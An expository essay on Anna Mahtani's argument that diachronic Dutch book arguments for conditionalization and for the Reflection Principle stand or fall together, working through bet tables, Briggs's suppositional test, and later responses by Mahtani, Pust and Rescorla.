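# Anna Mahtani's challenge to diachronic Dutch book arguments

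## Two Dutch books with the same structure

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a person a loss, even though the person finds each bet acceptable when it is offered. Philosophers use Dutch books to argue for rules of rational belief. They argue that anyone who breaks a given rule would accept such a set of bets, and that anyone who would accept it must have something wrong with their beliefs. A Dutch book is synchronic if the bookie offers all the bets at one time, and diachronic if the bookie offers them at different times.

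One much-cited diachronic Dutch book argument is used to defend conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. In *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), Anna Mahtani, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that neither this argument nor any other diachronic Dutch book argument gives any support to its conclusion. She starts from the fact that a Dutch book with the same structure can be used to defend the Reflection Principle, a rule about trusting one's own future opinions that most philosophers reject.

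### Credences and sure losses

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bayesians think a person's credences at any one time should obey the axioms of probability. These require that no credence is negative, that a necessary truth gets credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B when A and B cannot both be true.

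A bet is fair for an agent if its expected payoff is zero by her own credences at the time of the offer. For someone with credence 0.6 in rain, £0.60 is a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Alan, who has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals (W) and credence 0.5 that not all whales are mammals (not-W). The axioms require those two numbers to add up to 1. Alan regards both of these bets as fair:

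- on W, he pays £0.60 and gets £1 back if W is true;
- on not-W, he pays £0.50 and gets £1 back if W is false.

Exactly one of the bets pays out. Alan spends £1.10, collects £1.00 and is down £0.10 whatever the truth about whales.

Alan's loss is guaranteed in the sense that if he has these credences and takes these bets, he loses. It is not a necessary truth that he loses, because he could have had different credences and turned the bets down. Mahtani imagines a bookie who can see a spreadsheet of the agent's credences and knows nothing else about the world. This bookie can work out that Alan will lose. Betty, by contrast, pays £0.50 for a ticket worth £1 if a fair coin has landed heads. The coin landed tails, so she loses too, but no bookie could have predicted this from her credences, and nobody would call her irrational.

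Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the general form of a Dutch book argument for some norm N:

1. An agent's credences condone certain bets. If her credence in A is p, they condone buying or selling, at p times S, a ticket that pays S if A is true.
2. If her credences violate N, they condone a set of bets that ensures a net loss.
3. If her credences condone a set of bets that ensures a net loss, they are incoherent.

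It follows that anyone who violates N has incoherent credences. Incoherence here means a defect in the credences themselves, comparable to holding inconsistent beliefs.

Step 2 is mathematical, and nobody disputes it for the probability axioms. Briggs calls the other two steps somewhat controversial. Step 3 cannot rest on the danger of losing money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, an agent with defective credences may never meet a clever bookie, can refuse to bet, and might get the same bets with the sides reversed, which would give her a sure gain. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and on that view the monetary loss is only a symptom. Alan values a pair of tickets at £1.10 when he prices them one by one, although the pair is certain to pay exactly £1. That is a fault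 in his opinions whether or not anyone sells him the tickets.

### Lewis's book for conditionalization

Conditionalization is a rule for how credences should change over time. When an agent learns E and nothing more, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. This conditional credence, written Cr(H|E), is her credence in "H and E" divided by her credence in E. David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who violate conditionalization. Paul Teller published it in 1973, and Lewis's own text appeared only in 1999.

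Mahtani's later illustration is easier to follow than the original. Fred is a science student with an exciting but unlikely hypothesis, H, and he is about to run an experiment that will tell him whether E is true. He thinks that E is fairly unlikely (Cr(E) = 0.2) and that it would support H without settling it (Cr(H|E) = 0.7). But Fred is excitable, and if he learns E, his credence in H will jump to 0.9 instead of the 0.7 that conditionalization requires.

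The bookie offers Fred two bets before the experiment. In the side bet, Fred pays £0.04 and gets £0.20 back if E is true. In the conditional bet, Fred receives £0.70 and must pay out £1 if H is true, but the whole bet lapses if E is false. After the experiment, the bookie offers a late bet only if Fred has learned E. In this bet, Fred pays £0.90 and gets £1 back if H is true. Fred's net payoffs are as follows.

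| What happens | Side bet | Conditional bet | Late bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H | +£0.16 | −£0.30 | +£0.10 | −£0.04 |
| E and not-H | +£0.16 | +£0.70 | −£0.90 | −£0.04 |
| not-E | −£0.04 | £0 (lapses) | no offer | −£0.04 |

Each bet is fair by Fred's credences when the bookie offers it. For the side bet, a 0.2 chance of gaining £0.16 balances a 0.8 chance of losing £0.04, since both come to £0.032. For the conditional bet, Fred's credence in "E and H" is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and his credence in "E and not-H" is 0.06. The bet is fair because 0.14 × £0.30 and 0.06 × £0.70 are both £0.042. By the time of the late bet, his credence in H has risen to 0.9, and 0.9 × £0.10 equals 0.1 × £0.90. Together, the bets still lose him £0.04 in every row.

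If E is true, Fred has sold a ticket on H for £0.70 and bought an identical one for £0.90, so he loses £0.20 whether or not H is true. That alone would not make a Dutch book, because the trade never happens if E is false. The side bet pays Fred £0.16 if E is true and takes £0.04 from him if it is false, so he loses £0.04 overall in either case.

The same method works for any numbers. Let d be the agent's credence in E, n her credence in H given E, and r the credence in H that she will adopt on learning E. With £1 tickets, she loses d(r − n) whether or not E is true. If E is true, the conditional bet and the late bet together cost her r − n, and the side bet gives back (1 − d)(r − n). If E is false, the side bet alone costs her d(r − n). Fred loses 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = £0.04. If r is smaller than n, the bookie takes the opposite side of every bet. The agent avoids a loss only when r = n, that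 is, when she conditionalizes.

Briggs makes two assumptions about evidence explicit. The possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, meaning that they exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The agent must also have no chance of mistaking her evidence, so if she becomes certain of E, then E is true. Fred's bets show why the bookie needs both assumptions. Suppose the equipment might break, so that Fred could learn nothing. If E is true and the equipment has broken, the bookie never offers the late bet, and Fred gains £0.86 if H is false. Or suppose Fred could become certain of E by misreading a dial. If E is false and H is true, he loses £0.04 on the side bet, the conditional bet lapses, and he makes £0.10 on the late bet, for a profit of £0.06.

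According to Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, the partition assumption cannot be relaxed, because without it people who conditionalize can also face a sure loss. Suppose someone knows that a hidden card is red, white or blue, has credence 1/3 in each, and will learn either "it is not blue" or "it is not red", both of which are compatible with white. Whichever she learns, conditionalizing on it raises her credence in white to 1/2, so a bookie can buy a £1 ticket on white from her today for about £0.33 and sell it back tomorrow for £0.50. The assumption about mistakes is easier to give up. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) proves a version of Lewis's theorem for cases where the proposition the agent updates on may be false.

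The bookie must also know in advance how Fred will react to E. Mahtani distinguishes knowing how an agent is disposed to respond to evidence from merely foreseeing her future credences. For example, someone might have credence 1/2 in the morning that the cricket match will be cancelled, then see storm clouds and have credence 3/4 by lunchtime. A bookie who foresaw the change could buy a ticket from her for £0.50 and sell it back for £0.75, guaranteeing her a loss of £0.25, even though she only responded to what she saw. If this kind of foresight counted, every change of mind would be incoherent. Lewis's book therefore works only against a person with a settled disposition to respond to E in the wrong way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it shows at most that one should not plan to depart from conditionalization.

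### Van Fraassen's book for Reflection

Bas van Fraassen presented the second book in 1984, in a paper called "Belief and the Will". His Reflection Principle concerns an agent's present opinion about her own later opinions. Let Cr0 be her credences now and Cr1 her credences at some later time. The principle is that, for any claim A and any number r,

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r.

Her present credence in A, given that her later credence in A will be r, should be r. An agent who satisfies this condition treats her future self as an expert. If she is certain that she will have credence 0.9 in A next week, she has credence 0.9 in A already. If she is unsure what her credence will be, her credence now is the average of the credences she might come to have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This condition has some appeal. If she expects to read a reliable laboratory report tomorrow, and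 to take it in properly, it would be odd for her to regard tomorrow's opinion as worse than today's.

Delia, another of Mahtani's characters, has less trust in her later opinion. She has read that kebabs are healthy (call this H) and has credence 0.7 in it. She is going out for the evening and thinks she may get drunk and, by 10 pm, be irrationally convinced of H, with credence 0.9. Her present credence that this will happen is 0.2. Because being drunk would give her no evidence about H, her credence in H given that her 10 pm credence will be 0.9 is still 0.7, whereas Reflection requires it to be 0.9.

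The bookie can offer Delia Fred's three bets, replacing E with the proposition that her credence in H at 10 pm is 0.9. The side bet is now on that proposition, the conditional bet lapses if it is false, and the bookie offers the late bet at 10 pm only if it is true.

| What happens | Side bet | Conditional bet | Late bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pm credence is 0.9, and H | +£0.16 | −£0.30 | +£0.10 | −£0.04 |
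| 10 pm credence is 0.9, and not-H | +£0.16 | +£0.70 | −£0.90 | −£0.04 |
| 10 pm credence is not 0.9 | −£0.04 | £0 (lapses) | no offer | −£0.04 |

The fairness calculations use the same figures as in Fred's case, and the formula d(r − n) still applies, with d now standing for Delia's credence that she will come to have credence r. According to Briggs, the book requires that the agent's present conditional credence be well defined, that she still have some credence in the claim later on, and that she give the later credence in question a probability above zero. Delia meets all three conditions. The bookie needs less advance knowledge than in Fred's case because he can wait until 10 pm to see Delia's credence in H. In the bottom row, Delia loses £0.04 even if she drank only mineral water that evening and kept her credence at a sensible 0.7 throughout.

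### Why Reflection is hard to believe

Delia looks like a counterexample to Reflection, and philosophers have supplied many stronger ones. The best known is from David Christensen, who in 1991 imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people believe to degree 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms, though they can't. Someone who is certain that she is about to be under its influence is certain that she will soon have credence 0.99 that she can fly. Reflection therefore requires her to have that credence now, while she is sober.

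Mahtani notes in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, an earlier version of the 2012 article, that many of the published counterexamples need adjusting. A defender of conditionalization such as Briggs already counts a person who is certain that she will fail to conditionalize as incoherent, so her case poses no special problem for Reflection. A person who only suspects that she has been drugged makes a better example. Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 that somebody put LSQ in her coffee, and credence 0.01 that she can fly, drugged or not. The sure loss on £1 tickets is 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.01), or £0.49. If her suspicion about the coffee stays the same, she can reduce that loss only by raising her credence that she can fly, given that she comes to believe it.

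Failing memory causes the same difficulty. In an example of William Talbott's, a person eating spaghetti tonight expects to have forgotten the meal in a year. She expects her credence that she ate spaghetti tonight to be only 0.1 by then, because she eats it one night in ten. This gives her no reason to doubt what is on her plate now. The problem can also arise without drugs or forgetting. Briggs describes an agnostic who is thinking of joining a doctoral programme where all the professors are voluntarists about belief. She expects the atmosphere to turn her into a theist with credence 0.9, but enrolling would not be evidence that God exists.

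None of these people has made a mistake yet. They recognise that they might come to hold an opinion for bad reasons, and they decline to defer to it in advance. Calling them incoherent for this would treat an accurate view of their own fallibility as a kind of contradiction.

Reflection still has users. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), a physics paper that treats probabilities as the prices a gambler would call fair, derives Reflection from coherence and claims that no coherence argument compels the gambler to follow the ordinary Bayesian update rule without further assumptions. This is nearly the reverse of the usual philosophical verdict. It is at least a consistent way to take the diachronic books seriously, but it implies that the woman with the suspicious coffee is incoherent.

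Most philosophers reject van Fraassen's conclusion, so they must explain where his argument fails. Christensen distrusted any book whose bets are spread over time, which means giving up Lewis's argument as well. Briggs hoped to keep Lewis's argument by using a test that separates the two books, and Mahtani attacks that test. The books are hard to separate because their payoffs are the same, every bet is fair when it is offered, and the loss is equally certain. Unless someone can explain why it matters that Fred's late bet depends on his learning E and Delia's on her coming to have a credence of 0.9, Lewis's book gives no reason to call Fred irrational that doesn't apply equally to Delia, who merely suspects that drink may cloud her judgement.

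## Briggs's test and Mahtani's counterexample

Briggs agrees that Delia's three bets form a Dutch book and will lose her £0.04 however her evening goes. But Briggs denies that every Dutch book is a sign of incoherence. Some show only that the agent doubts herself, which a reasonable person may well do.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

A person who believes both P and not-P is incoherent, because there is no possible world at which both beliefs are true. But if a person believes *that she believes* both P and not-P, this belief could be true, since people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, and she may even have good evidence for it. Briggs calls her self-doubting, meaning that she suspects herself of incoherence but may be coherent.

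She still can't be right about everything, because if she holds both beliefs, one of them is false, and if she doesn't, she is wrong about herself. Briggs compares this with Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, in which someone believes that it is raining and believes that she does not believe it. She must be wrong somewhere, yet it could rain without her believing it. Briggs takes from Moore a way to tell such cases from real contradictions, which is to ask what a person can coherently suppose. She can coherently suppose that it is raining and that she has failed to notice, but not that it is both raining and not raining.

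The suppositional test applies this idea to bets. A set of bets is a Dutch book if it loses at every possible world where the agent's credences would lead her to accept it. To test whether it also reveals incoherence, Briggs takes the bets the agent actually accepts and works out what they would pay at other worlds, including worlds where her credences are different and she would have turned the bets down. The agent is incoherent only if the bets lose at all of these worlds. Briggs includes worlds where she would decline the bets because her credences can determine both which bets she accepts and, if some of the bets are about her own credences, who wins them. The test therefore keeps her actual bets fixed while letting the facts about her credences vary.

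Briggs shows that the distinction does not depend on time, using an example in which all the bets are placed at once. Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that a woman's credences in A, in B and in "A or B" add up correctly, but she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her credence in "A or B" is too high by 0.1. She will regard as fair a bet that pays her £0.08 if she has made this mistake and costs her £0.02 if she hasn't. The bookie also has her buy a £1 ticket on "A or B" and sell £1 tickets on A and on B, at prices set by her credences. All three tickets lapse unless she has made the mistake. If she has made it, she loses £0.10 on the tickets and wins £0.08 on the first bet. If she hasn't, she loses £0.02 on the first bet. She loses £0.02 either way, so this is a Dutch book. But her credences do add up, so the prices of the three tickets she actually trades cancel out. At a world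 where she has made the mistake, the bets she actually accepted would therefore leave her £0.08 better off, and by the suppositional test she is merely self-doubting.

### Which worlds count

For Delia and Fred, the test depends on what their bets would pay at worlds where the bookie's offers do not match the facts. Let X stand for "Delia's credence at 10 pm is 0.9" in her case and E in Fred's. The sums are the same for both.

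| Bets accepted | X and H | X and not-H | not-X and H | not-X and not-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side bet and conditional bet | −£0.14 | +£0.86 | −£0.04 | −£0.04 |
| All three bets | −£0.04 | −£0.04 | +£0.06 | −£0.94 |

The bookie offers the late bet only if X is true, so in practice both of them always lose £0.04. The other figures matter only for the test.

Suppose Delia stays sober and her credence at 10 pm is still 0.7. She has accepted only the side bet and the conditional bet. At a world where she got drunk and became 0.9 confident that kebabs are healthy, although they aren't, she would win £0.16 and £0.70 on those bets, respectively, for a total of £0.86. So her bets do not lose at every world, and she is self-doubting rather than incoherent. Briggs finds this result natural, because violating Reflection means suspecting that one will fail to conditionalize. Someone who might be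 about to swallow LSQ ought to suspect that.

Fred's case needs an extra assumption. If E is true, Fred learns it and accepts all three bets, which would earn him £0.06 at a world where E is false and H is true. As Mahtani pointed out in 2015, if that world counted, the test would give the same result for Fred as for Delia and so fail to distinguish the two books. Briggs rules it out by adopting Lewis's assumption that the agent cannot be mistaken about his evidence. The only worlds that count are suppositional worlds, at which everything that is evidence for the agent is true. Fred has learned E, so E is true at all of them and he loses £0.04 at each. If he had learned not-E, he would have accepted only the early bets, E would be false at every suppositional world, and he would again lose £0.04 at each.

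Fred fails the test because he finds out whether E is true, but Delia passes because nobody has assumed that she finds out at 10 pm whether her credence is 0.9.

### The Adapted Reflection Principle

People do not always know their own credences, but sometimes they do. Mahtani's counterexample in *Diachronic Dutch Books* is an agent like Delia who has this knowledge. She meets three conditions:

- SUSPICION: Cr0(Cr1(A) = r) = d, where d is more than 0 and less than 1. She thinks she might come to have credence r in A.
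- CONDITIONAL CREDENCE: Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = n, where n is different from r. She would not defer to that later opinion.
- SELF-KNOWLEDGE: if her later credence in A is r, she will then be certain that it is, and if it is not r, she will be certain that it is not.

An agent who meets the first two conditions violates the ordinary Reflection Principle. Mahtani's Adapted Reflection Principle is weaker, since only agents who meet all three violate it. SELF-KNOWLEDGE requires only that the agent know whether her later credence is r. She need not know exactly what that credence is, or foresee at the start that she will know whether it is r.

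The bookie offers the agent the same bets as Delia. If her later credence is r, she accepts all three bets and knows that her credence is r. That knowledge is part of her evidence, so X is true at every suppositional world, and she loses d(r − n) at each. If her later credence is not r, she accepts only the two early bets and knows that her credence is not r, so X is false at every suppositional world. This excludes the worlds where the early bets would have made Delia £0.86. The agent again loses d(r − n) at every remaining world, so she is incoherent by Briggs's test.

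Mahtani thinks this verdict is plainly wrong, and she adapts William Talbott's spaghetti case to show why. In her version, the diner suspects, but is not certain, that she will forget tonight's meal. If she does forget, her credence that she ate spaghetti will be 0.1. Someone will later offer the diner a bet on whether she ate spaghetti that night, and her response will show her whether her credence is 0.1.

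Suppose, for example, that tonight she has credence 0.98 that she is eating spaghetti, whether or not she will forget it, and credence 0.5 that she will forget. The bookie sells her a ticket tonight for £0.98 that pays £1 if she is eating spaghetti, but the sale is void unless her credence later falls to 0.1. She also takes a side bet that pays her £0.44 if her credence falls to 0.1 and costs her £0.44 if it doesn't. If it falls, the bookie buys the ticket back for £0.10, so she loses £0.88 on the ticket and wins £0.44 on the side bet, a net loss of £0.44. If it doesn't fall, the ticket sale is void and she loses £0.44 on the side bet.

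Now suppose that her memory does not fail. Without the later offer, she might not know her own credence, and the worlds that count would include some where she ate spaghetti and forgot it. In those worlds, her two early bets would make £0.46, so she would pass the test. With the offer, she notices that she is still confident that she ate spaghetti, so those worlds no longer count and she fails. It is hard to see how learning a truth about her own state of mind could turn a sensible doubt about her memory into something like a contradiction.

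### Has she conditionalized?

The argument is weaker if the diner does forget. Her credence is then 0.1, and the offer makes her certain of that. If this is all she learns, conditionalizing would require her credence in spaghetti to be 0.98, which was her credence tonight on the supposition that her later credence would be 0.1. So she has not conditionalized. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, proves this as a general result about agents who violate Reflection for r and then correctly learn that their credence is r. Briggs can therefore call the forgetful diner incoherent, because by incoherence over time Briggs means failing to conditionalize.

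The real problem is the diner who remembers, who learns that her credence in spaghetti is not 0.1. Her credence in spaghetti on that supposition was 0.98, and it is still 0.98. She has conditionalized correctly and made no mistake at any point, yet she loses £0.44 at every suppositional world.

A defender of Briggs might answer that Fred also never gets the chance to overreact when E is false, and he fails the test because of how he would have responded to E. Perhaps the diner likewise fails because of how she would have responded if her memory had gone. But the bets lose just as much for a woman whose memory is perfect and who only doubts it, so the loss cannot reveal a bad disposition. Moreover, Fred could have been disposed to respond to E with a credence of 0.7, but nobody can correctly learn that her credence is 0.1 and respond with a different one, since what she had learned would then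 be false. The diner can escape the loss only by changing her opinions at dinner about her memory or about what forgetting would show, and there was nothing wrong with those opinions.

An agent who ends up with credence r can also have conditionalized, provided that she learns something besides what her credence is. Suppose Delia could reach 0.9 at 10 pm either by drinking or by reading a sound medical review, and she assigns each a probability of 0.1. Her credence in H is 0.7 given the drinking and 0.9 given the review, so it is 0.8 given that her later credence will be 0.9, which violates Reflection. If she reads the review, moves to 0.9 and knows it, she has responded to all her evidence as she should. The bookie still takes £0.02 from her at every suppositional world. Mahtani doesn't use such a case, but it would serve her purpose as well as the case of the diner who remembers.

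### Briggs's reply

According to *Diachronic Dutch Books*, the earlier version of Mahtani's article, Briggs was willing in correspondence to accept that anyone who violates the Adapted Reflection Principle is incoherent. Such an agent either has incoherent credences at the start or is not a "conditionalizer", meaning someone who knows for certain that she will conditionalize. Briggs wrote, "It's not good enough to end up having conditionalized by sheer luck," so the diner whose memory happens to hold does not qualify.

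This reply draws on Qualified Reflection, a principle from Briggs's 2009 paper. The principle requires an agent to obey Reflection only if she is certain that she will update by conditionalizing and that the evidence she updates on will be true. Briggs derives it from the probability axioms and some idealizing assumptions, including that the agent knows her own present credences and that her possible pieces of evidence form a partition.

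To see how the proof works, suppose a chemist is waiting for one of several possible laboratory results, two of which would take her credence in A to 0.9. If she is certain that she will conditionalize on a true result, then she is certain that her credence in A will be 0.9 if and only if she gets one of those two results. Her present credence in A is 0.9 given either result, so it is also 0.9 given that her later credence will be 0.9, as Reflection requires.

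Briggs uses the two conditions to sort the counterexamples to Reflection. If LSQ works by inflating people's confidence beyond what their evidence supports, someone who suspects she has taken it cannot be certain that she will conditionalize. If it works by making them believe false evidence, she cannot be certain that her evidence will be true. She need not defer to her later self in either case. In an example from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small university expects to come to doubt a discovery, as most such scientists justifiably do. Briggs holds that this scientist meets both conditions and should already take the expected doubts into account.

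So an agent who violates Reflection and satisfies the idealizing assumptions is not certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. But this is true of Delia as well as the diner. If coherence required certainty that one will conditionalize, Delia would have been incoherent from the start, whether or not she ever learned her own credence, and the suppositional test would be unnecessary. Mahtani similarly objects that the reply conflicts with Briggs's wider aim of distinguishing agents who fail to conditionalize from agents who merely suspect that they might.

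The reply also fits badly with the advice that Briggs gives to fallible people. The 2009 paper concedes that few agents are certain that they will keep conditionalizing, and it offers the others a rule called Distorted Reflection:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects r to be too high, compared with what conditionalizing on true evidence would give. For Delia, D is 0.2, so her credence in H given that her later credence will be 0.9 should be 0.7. For the diner, D is −0.88, and the corresponding credence should be 0.98. Both have these credences. On Briggs's reply, the diner follows the rule but counts as incoherent once she finds out whether her credence has changed.

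Mahtani herself answers that the reply sets the standard for coherence too high. She describes a woman watching a game of chess. An extremely reliable chess master tells the woman that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules well enough to work out which player it is, but she can't be bothered, so she guesses, correctly. Mahtani allows that this may be irrational but finds it far from obvious that it is incoherent. Mahtani then changes the case so that the woman works quickly through the possible moves and reaches the right answer, confident but not quite certain that she has reasoned correctly. For all the woman knows, she might have failed to conditionalize, but it seems unreasonable to call her incoherent for that.

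The chess example is less persuasive than the spaghetti example. The position and the rules determine which player can force the mate, and the probability axioms require credence 1 in whatever follows from what one is certain of. A strict Bayesian can therefore say that the woman was already incoherent before she guessed, for a reason that has nothing to do with updating. The diner is not open to this objection, because she doubts her memory, an ordinary matter of fact about which a coherent person can be uncertain. Rescorla likewise denies that a rational agent must be certain that she will conditionalize, and he agrees with Mahtani that the suppositional test fails.

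### From one failed test to every diachronic book

In the abstract of the published article, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, Mahtani goes well beyond the failure of the test, concluding that nothing is left to justify treating some diachronic Dutch book arguments differently from others, and that we "ought to reject them all". In the earlier version, she writes slightly more cautiously that "it seems" the arguments for conditionalization and Reflection must either both succeed or both fail.

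This inference is partly sound, since anyone who relies on Lewis's Dutch book has to identify a feature that it has and van Fraassen's lacks. But Mahtani has examined only one proposal for that feature. Her counterexample shows that Briggs's test fails to draw this distinction correctly, though another test might succeed. It shifts the burden of proof to defenders of Lewis's argument without showing that they cannot meet it. It also does not affect arguments for conditionalization that do not use Dutch books.

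A replacement test has to do more than seemed necessary before 2012, though. A test that separated Fred from Delia could rely on the fact that Fred learns whether X is true and Delia need not. A replacement has to separate Fred from the diner who remembers, and both of them learn whether X is true. The obvious remaining difference is that X is about an experiment in Fred's case and about the diner's own credence in hers. Briggs ends the paper with this contrast, saying that the book for Reflection involves beliefs about one's own beliefs and the book for conditionalization does not. But the suppositional test ignores what the evidence is about, as long as it is true.

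## Later attempts to separate the two arguments

In a 2015 paper, three years after calling for the rejection of every diachronic Dutch book argument, Mahtani proposed a way to dismiss van Fraassen's without dismissing Lewis's. She changed the definition of a guaranteed loss, and Rescorla changed it in a different way in 2023. Under both definitions, van Fraassen's bets do not guarantee Delia a loss, but neither philosopher claims that Lewis's argument for conditionalization succeeds.

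### Charlotte and the hidden dictionary

Mahtani begins with a bet that involves no passage of time. Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only credence 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A bookie gives her £0.80, and in return she must pay £1 if her credence is 0.75. Her credences make the bet fair, since a 0.8 chance of losing £0.20 balances a 0.2 chance of gaining £0.80. Because her credence is in fact 0.75, she will lose £0.20, and a bookie with her credences on a spreadsheet can see both that she will accept the bet and that she will lose it.

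On the usual definition, therefore, Charlotte is as incoherent as Alan in the whale example, and so is anyone who is unsure of her own credences. Mahtani finds this excessive. A coherent person can be unsure of her blood group, or of whether she is in love, and Mahtani sees no reason why credences should be different.

Mahtani bases her solution on logical consistency. A set of sentences is logically consistent if the non-logical words could be given meanings that make all the sentences true together, while words like "all" and "not" keep their usual meanings. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is deluded but not inconsistent, because the sentence would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. Someone who also believes that there is a pencil that is not a fish is inconsistent, because no choice of meanings makes both sentences true. Mahtani similarly counts an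 agent as incoherent if and only if the agent would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the non-logical words.

The bookie still has the spreadsheet, but now he can see only the logical form of each sentence and doesn't know what the non-logical words mean. He can still beat Alan, because whatever "All whales are mammals" means, either it or its negation is true, so exactly one of Alan's tickets pays. But he can't be sure of beating Charlotte. For all he knows, "credence" means half of what people ordinarily call credence. On that reading, Charlotte's "credence" is 0.375, so it is false that her "credence" is 0.75, and she keeps the £0.80.

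Delia escapes in the same way. The bookie can see from the spreadsheet whether the number beside H at 10 pm is 0.9, so he knows when to offer the late bet. But the conditional bet is in force only if the *sentence* "Delia's credence in H at 10 pm is 0.9" is true, and that depends on what the sentence means. There are two cases:

- If the number is 0.9, let "credence" mean half-credence and let H be true. The conditional bet lapses, but the late bet stands. Delia loses £0.04 on the side bet and wins £0.10 on the late bet, a profit of £0.06.
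- If the number is still 0.7, let "credence" mean nine-sevenths of a credence and let H be false. The sentence is now true, since nine-sevenths of 0.7 is 0.9, and Delia makes £0.86 on her two early bets.

Fred's bets are about E and H, and the bookie offers the late bet if he sees that Fred has become certain of "E". Mahtani argues that the meaning of "E" makes no difference here, because the conditional bet and the late bet still take effect in the same cases, and Fred still loses £0.04.

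This explanation of the difference does not depend on time. Mahtani points out that a version of Reflection about one's *current* credences also has counterexamples. Suppose a woman wonders whether she has a credence of exactly 0.5 in anything, and let Q be the claim that she does. She thinks her credence in Q itself might be 0.5, and if it is, Q is true. So her credence in Q, given that her credence in Q is 0.5, should be 1. A bookie could offer her bets like Delia's all at once, and for the same reason they would not show that she is incoherent.

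This result is much milder than the conclusion of *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*. Van Fraassen's argument now has a fault that Lewis's does not share, so it no longer gives a reason to distrust Lewis's. Mahtani leaves open whether Lewis's argument works, because that depends on whether the bookie should be allowed to know in advance how Fred would respond to E.

### Objections to the logical-form test

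The result for Fred depends on an assumption about "E". After the experiment he is certain of "E", but if "E" can mean anything, it can mean that all pencils are fish. The conditional bet would then be called off while the late bet stood, and Fred would make £0.06 if H was true. Mahtani avoids this problem by taking for granted that Fred becomes certain of "E" only if it is true, whatever it means. But with that assumption, the bookie can also beat the diner from Mahtani's own counterexample to Briggs. The diner becomes certain of a sentence about her credence exactly when it is true, and a bookie who can't read the sentence can't tell that it is about her credence rather than an experiment. The diner therefore fails the new test, as she failed Briggs's. Dropping the assumption would let Fred pass along with Delia. The 2015 paper mentions the earlier argument against Briggs but doesn't apply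 the new definition to the diner.

In *Dutch Books and Logical Form* (2021), Pust makes two other objections. The first is that rationality requires certainty about some things that are not truths of logic, such as that nothing is red and green all over, or that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C.

Suppose a man has credence 0.4 that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, but only 0.2 that Ann is taller than Carol. A bookie sells him a £1 ticket on the first claim for £0.40 and buys a £1 ticket on the second from him for £0.20. The man is £0.20 down, and if the ticket he bought pays, so does the one he sold. He therefore loses at least £0.20. But a bookie who doesn't know what "taller than" means can't be sure the man will lose. If it meant "the mother of", Ann could be Beth's mother and Beth could be Carol's without Ann being Carol's, and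 the man would then make £0.80.

Pust considers people like this just as incoherent as Alan. Mahtani could answer that the man has made a mistake about tallness, not logic, much like the person who thinks pencils are fish. This answer is consistent, but it gives up many Dutch books that look as convincing as Alan's. Demanding certainty in every necessary truth would not help either, because water is necessarily H2O, yet a rational person who knows no chemistry can doubt it.

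Mahtani notices a case where the definition is too harsh. The sentence "There are at least two things" contains only logical words, so keeping the dictionary from the bookie doesn't hide its meaning. A bookie who knows that there are at least two things could therefore guarantee a loss for anyone with credence 0.6 in the sentence, though such a person seems deluded rather than incoherent. She suggests that the bookie should not know any facts that would let him rule out a logically possible world.

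Pust's second objection concerns which expressions count as logical vocabulary. As well as "all" and "not", logicians study belief, knowledge, time and indexicals, which are words such as "I" and "now" whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. If "my current credence" counts as logical vocabulary, the bookie can't take it to mean half-credence. He sees 0.75 beside a sentence L, and 0.8 beside "my current credence in L is 0.75". He doesn't know that L is about London, but he knows that it is the same L both times, and that is enough for him to win Charlotte's £0.20.

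Pust also rejects the comparison with blood groups. People can't find out their blood group by introspection, and having the wrong one doesn't make them irrational, but it is at least tempting to think that a rational person should know her own mind.

Pust develops this objection only for credences at a single time, but says that it also applies to Reflection because Mahtani treats Charlotte and Delia alike. The objection may need some adjustment for Delia, because her bets are about her credence at 10 pm and Pust allows that the bookie could misread the name of a time. The logic would have to include an expression such as "my credence four hours from now". But the two objections together put Mahtani in a difficult position, because a richer logic would answer part of the first and strengthen the second.

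Rescorla objects to the reinterpretation itself. People bet on what a sentence means, and they can't judge whether a bet is worth taking until they have settled its meaning. Delia's bet is about her credence, so it is hard to see why a profit on a different bet, about her half-credence, should count in her favour. Mahtani could reply that logicians routinely reinterpret sentences to show that an argument is invalid, without suggesting that anyone meant the sentences that way. But this reply only helps if incoherence is always a matter of logical form, which Pust denies.

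### A bookie who can make mistakes

Rescorla's own proposal concerns how the bookie knows what to do at 10 pm, rather than the meanings. The bookie is supposed to offer the late bet if and only if Delia's credence is 0.9. Suppose she is drunk and her credence is 0.9, but he thinks she is sober and goes home without offering the bet. If kebabs aren't healthy, she keeps the £0.86 from her early bets. Rescorla argues that a loss is not guaranteed if it depends on the bookie never misjudging what someone else thinks.

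Van Fraassen might say that Delia surely knows her own credence, and that it is only fair to let the bookie know what she knows. Rescorla denies that she must know it. Nobody can tell a credence of exactly 0.9 from one that is slightly lower, and people also make large mistakes about their own credences. For example, a defence lawyer might think his client is guilty but have convinced himself that he doesn't think so.

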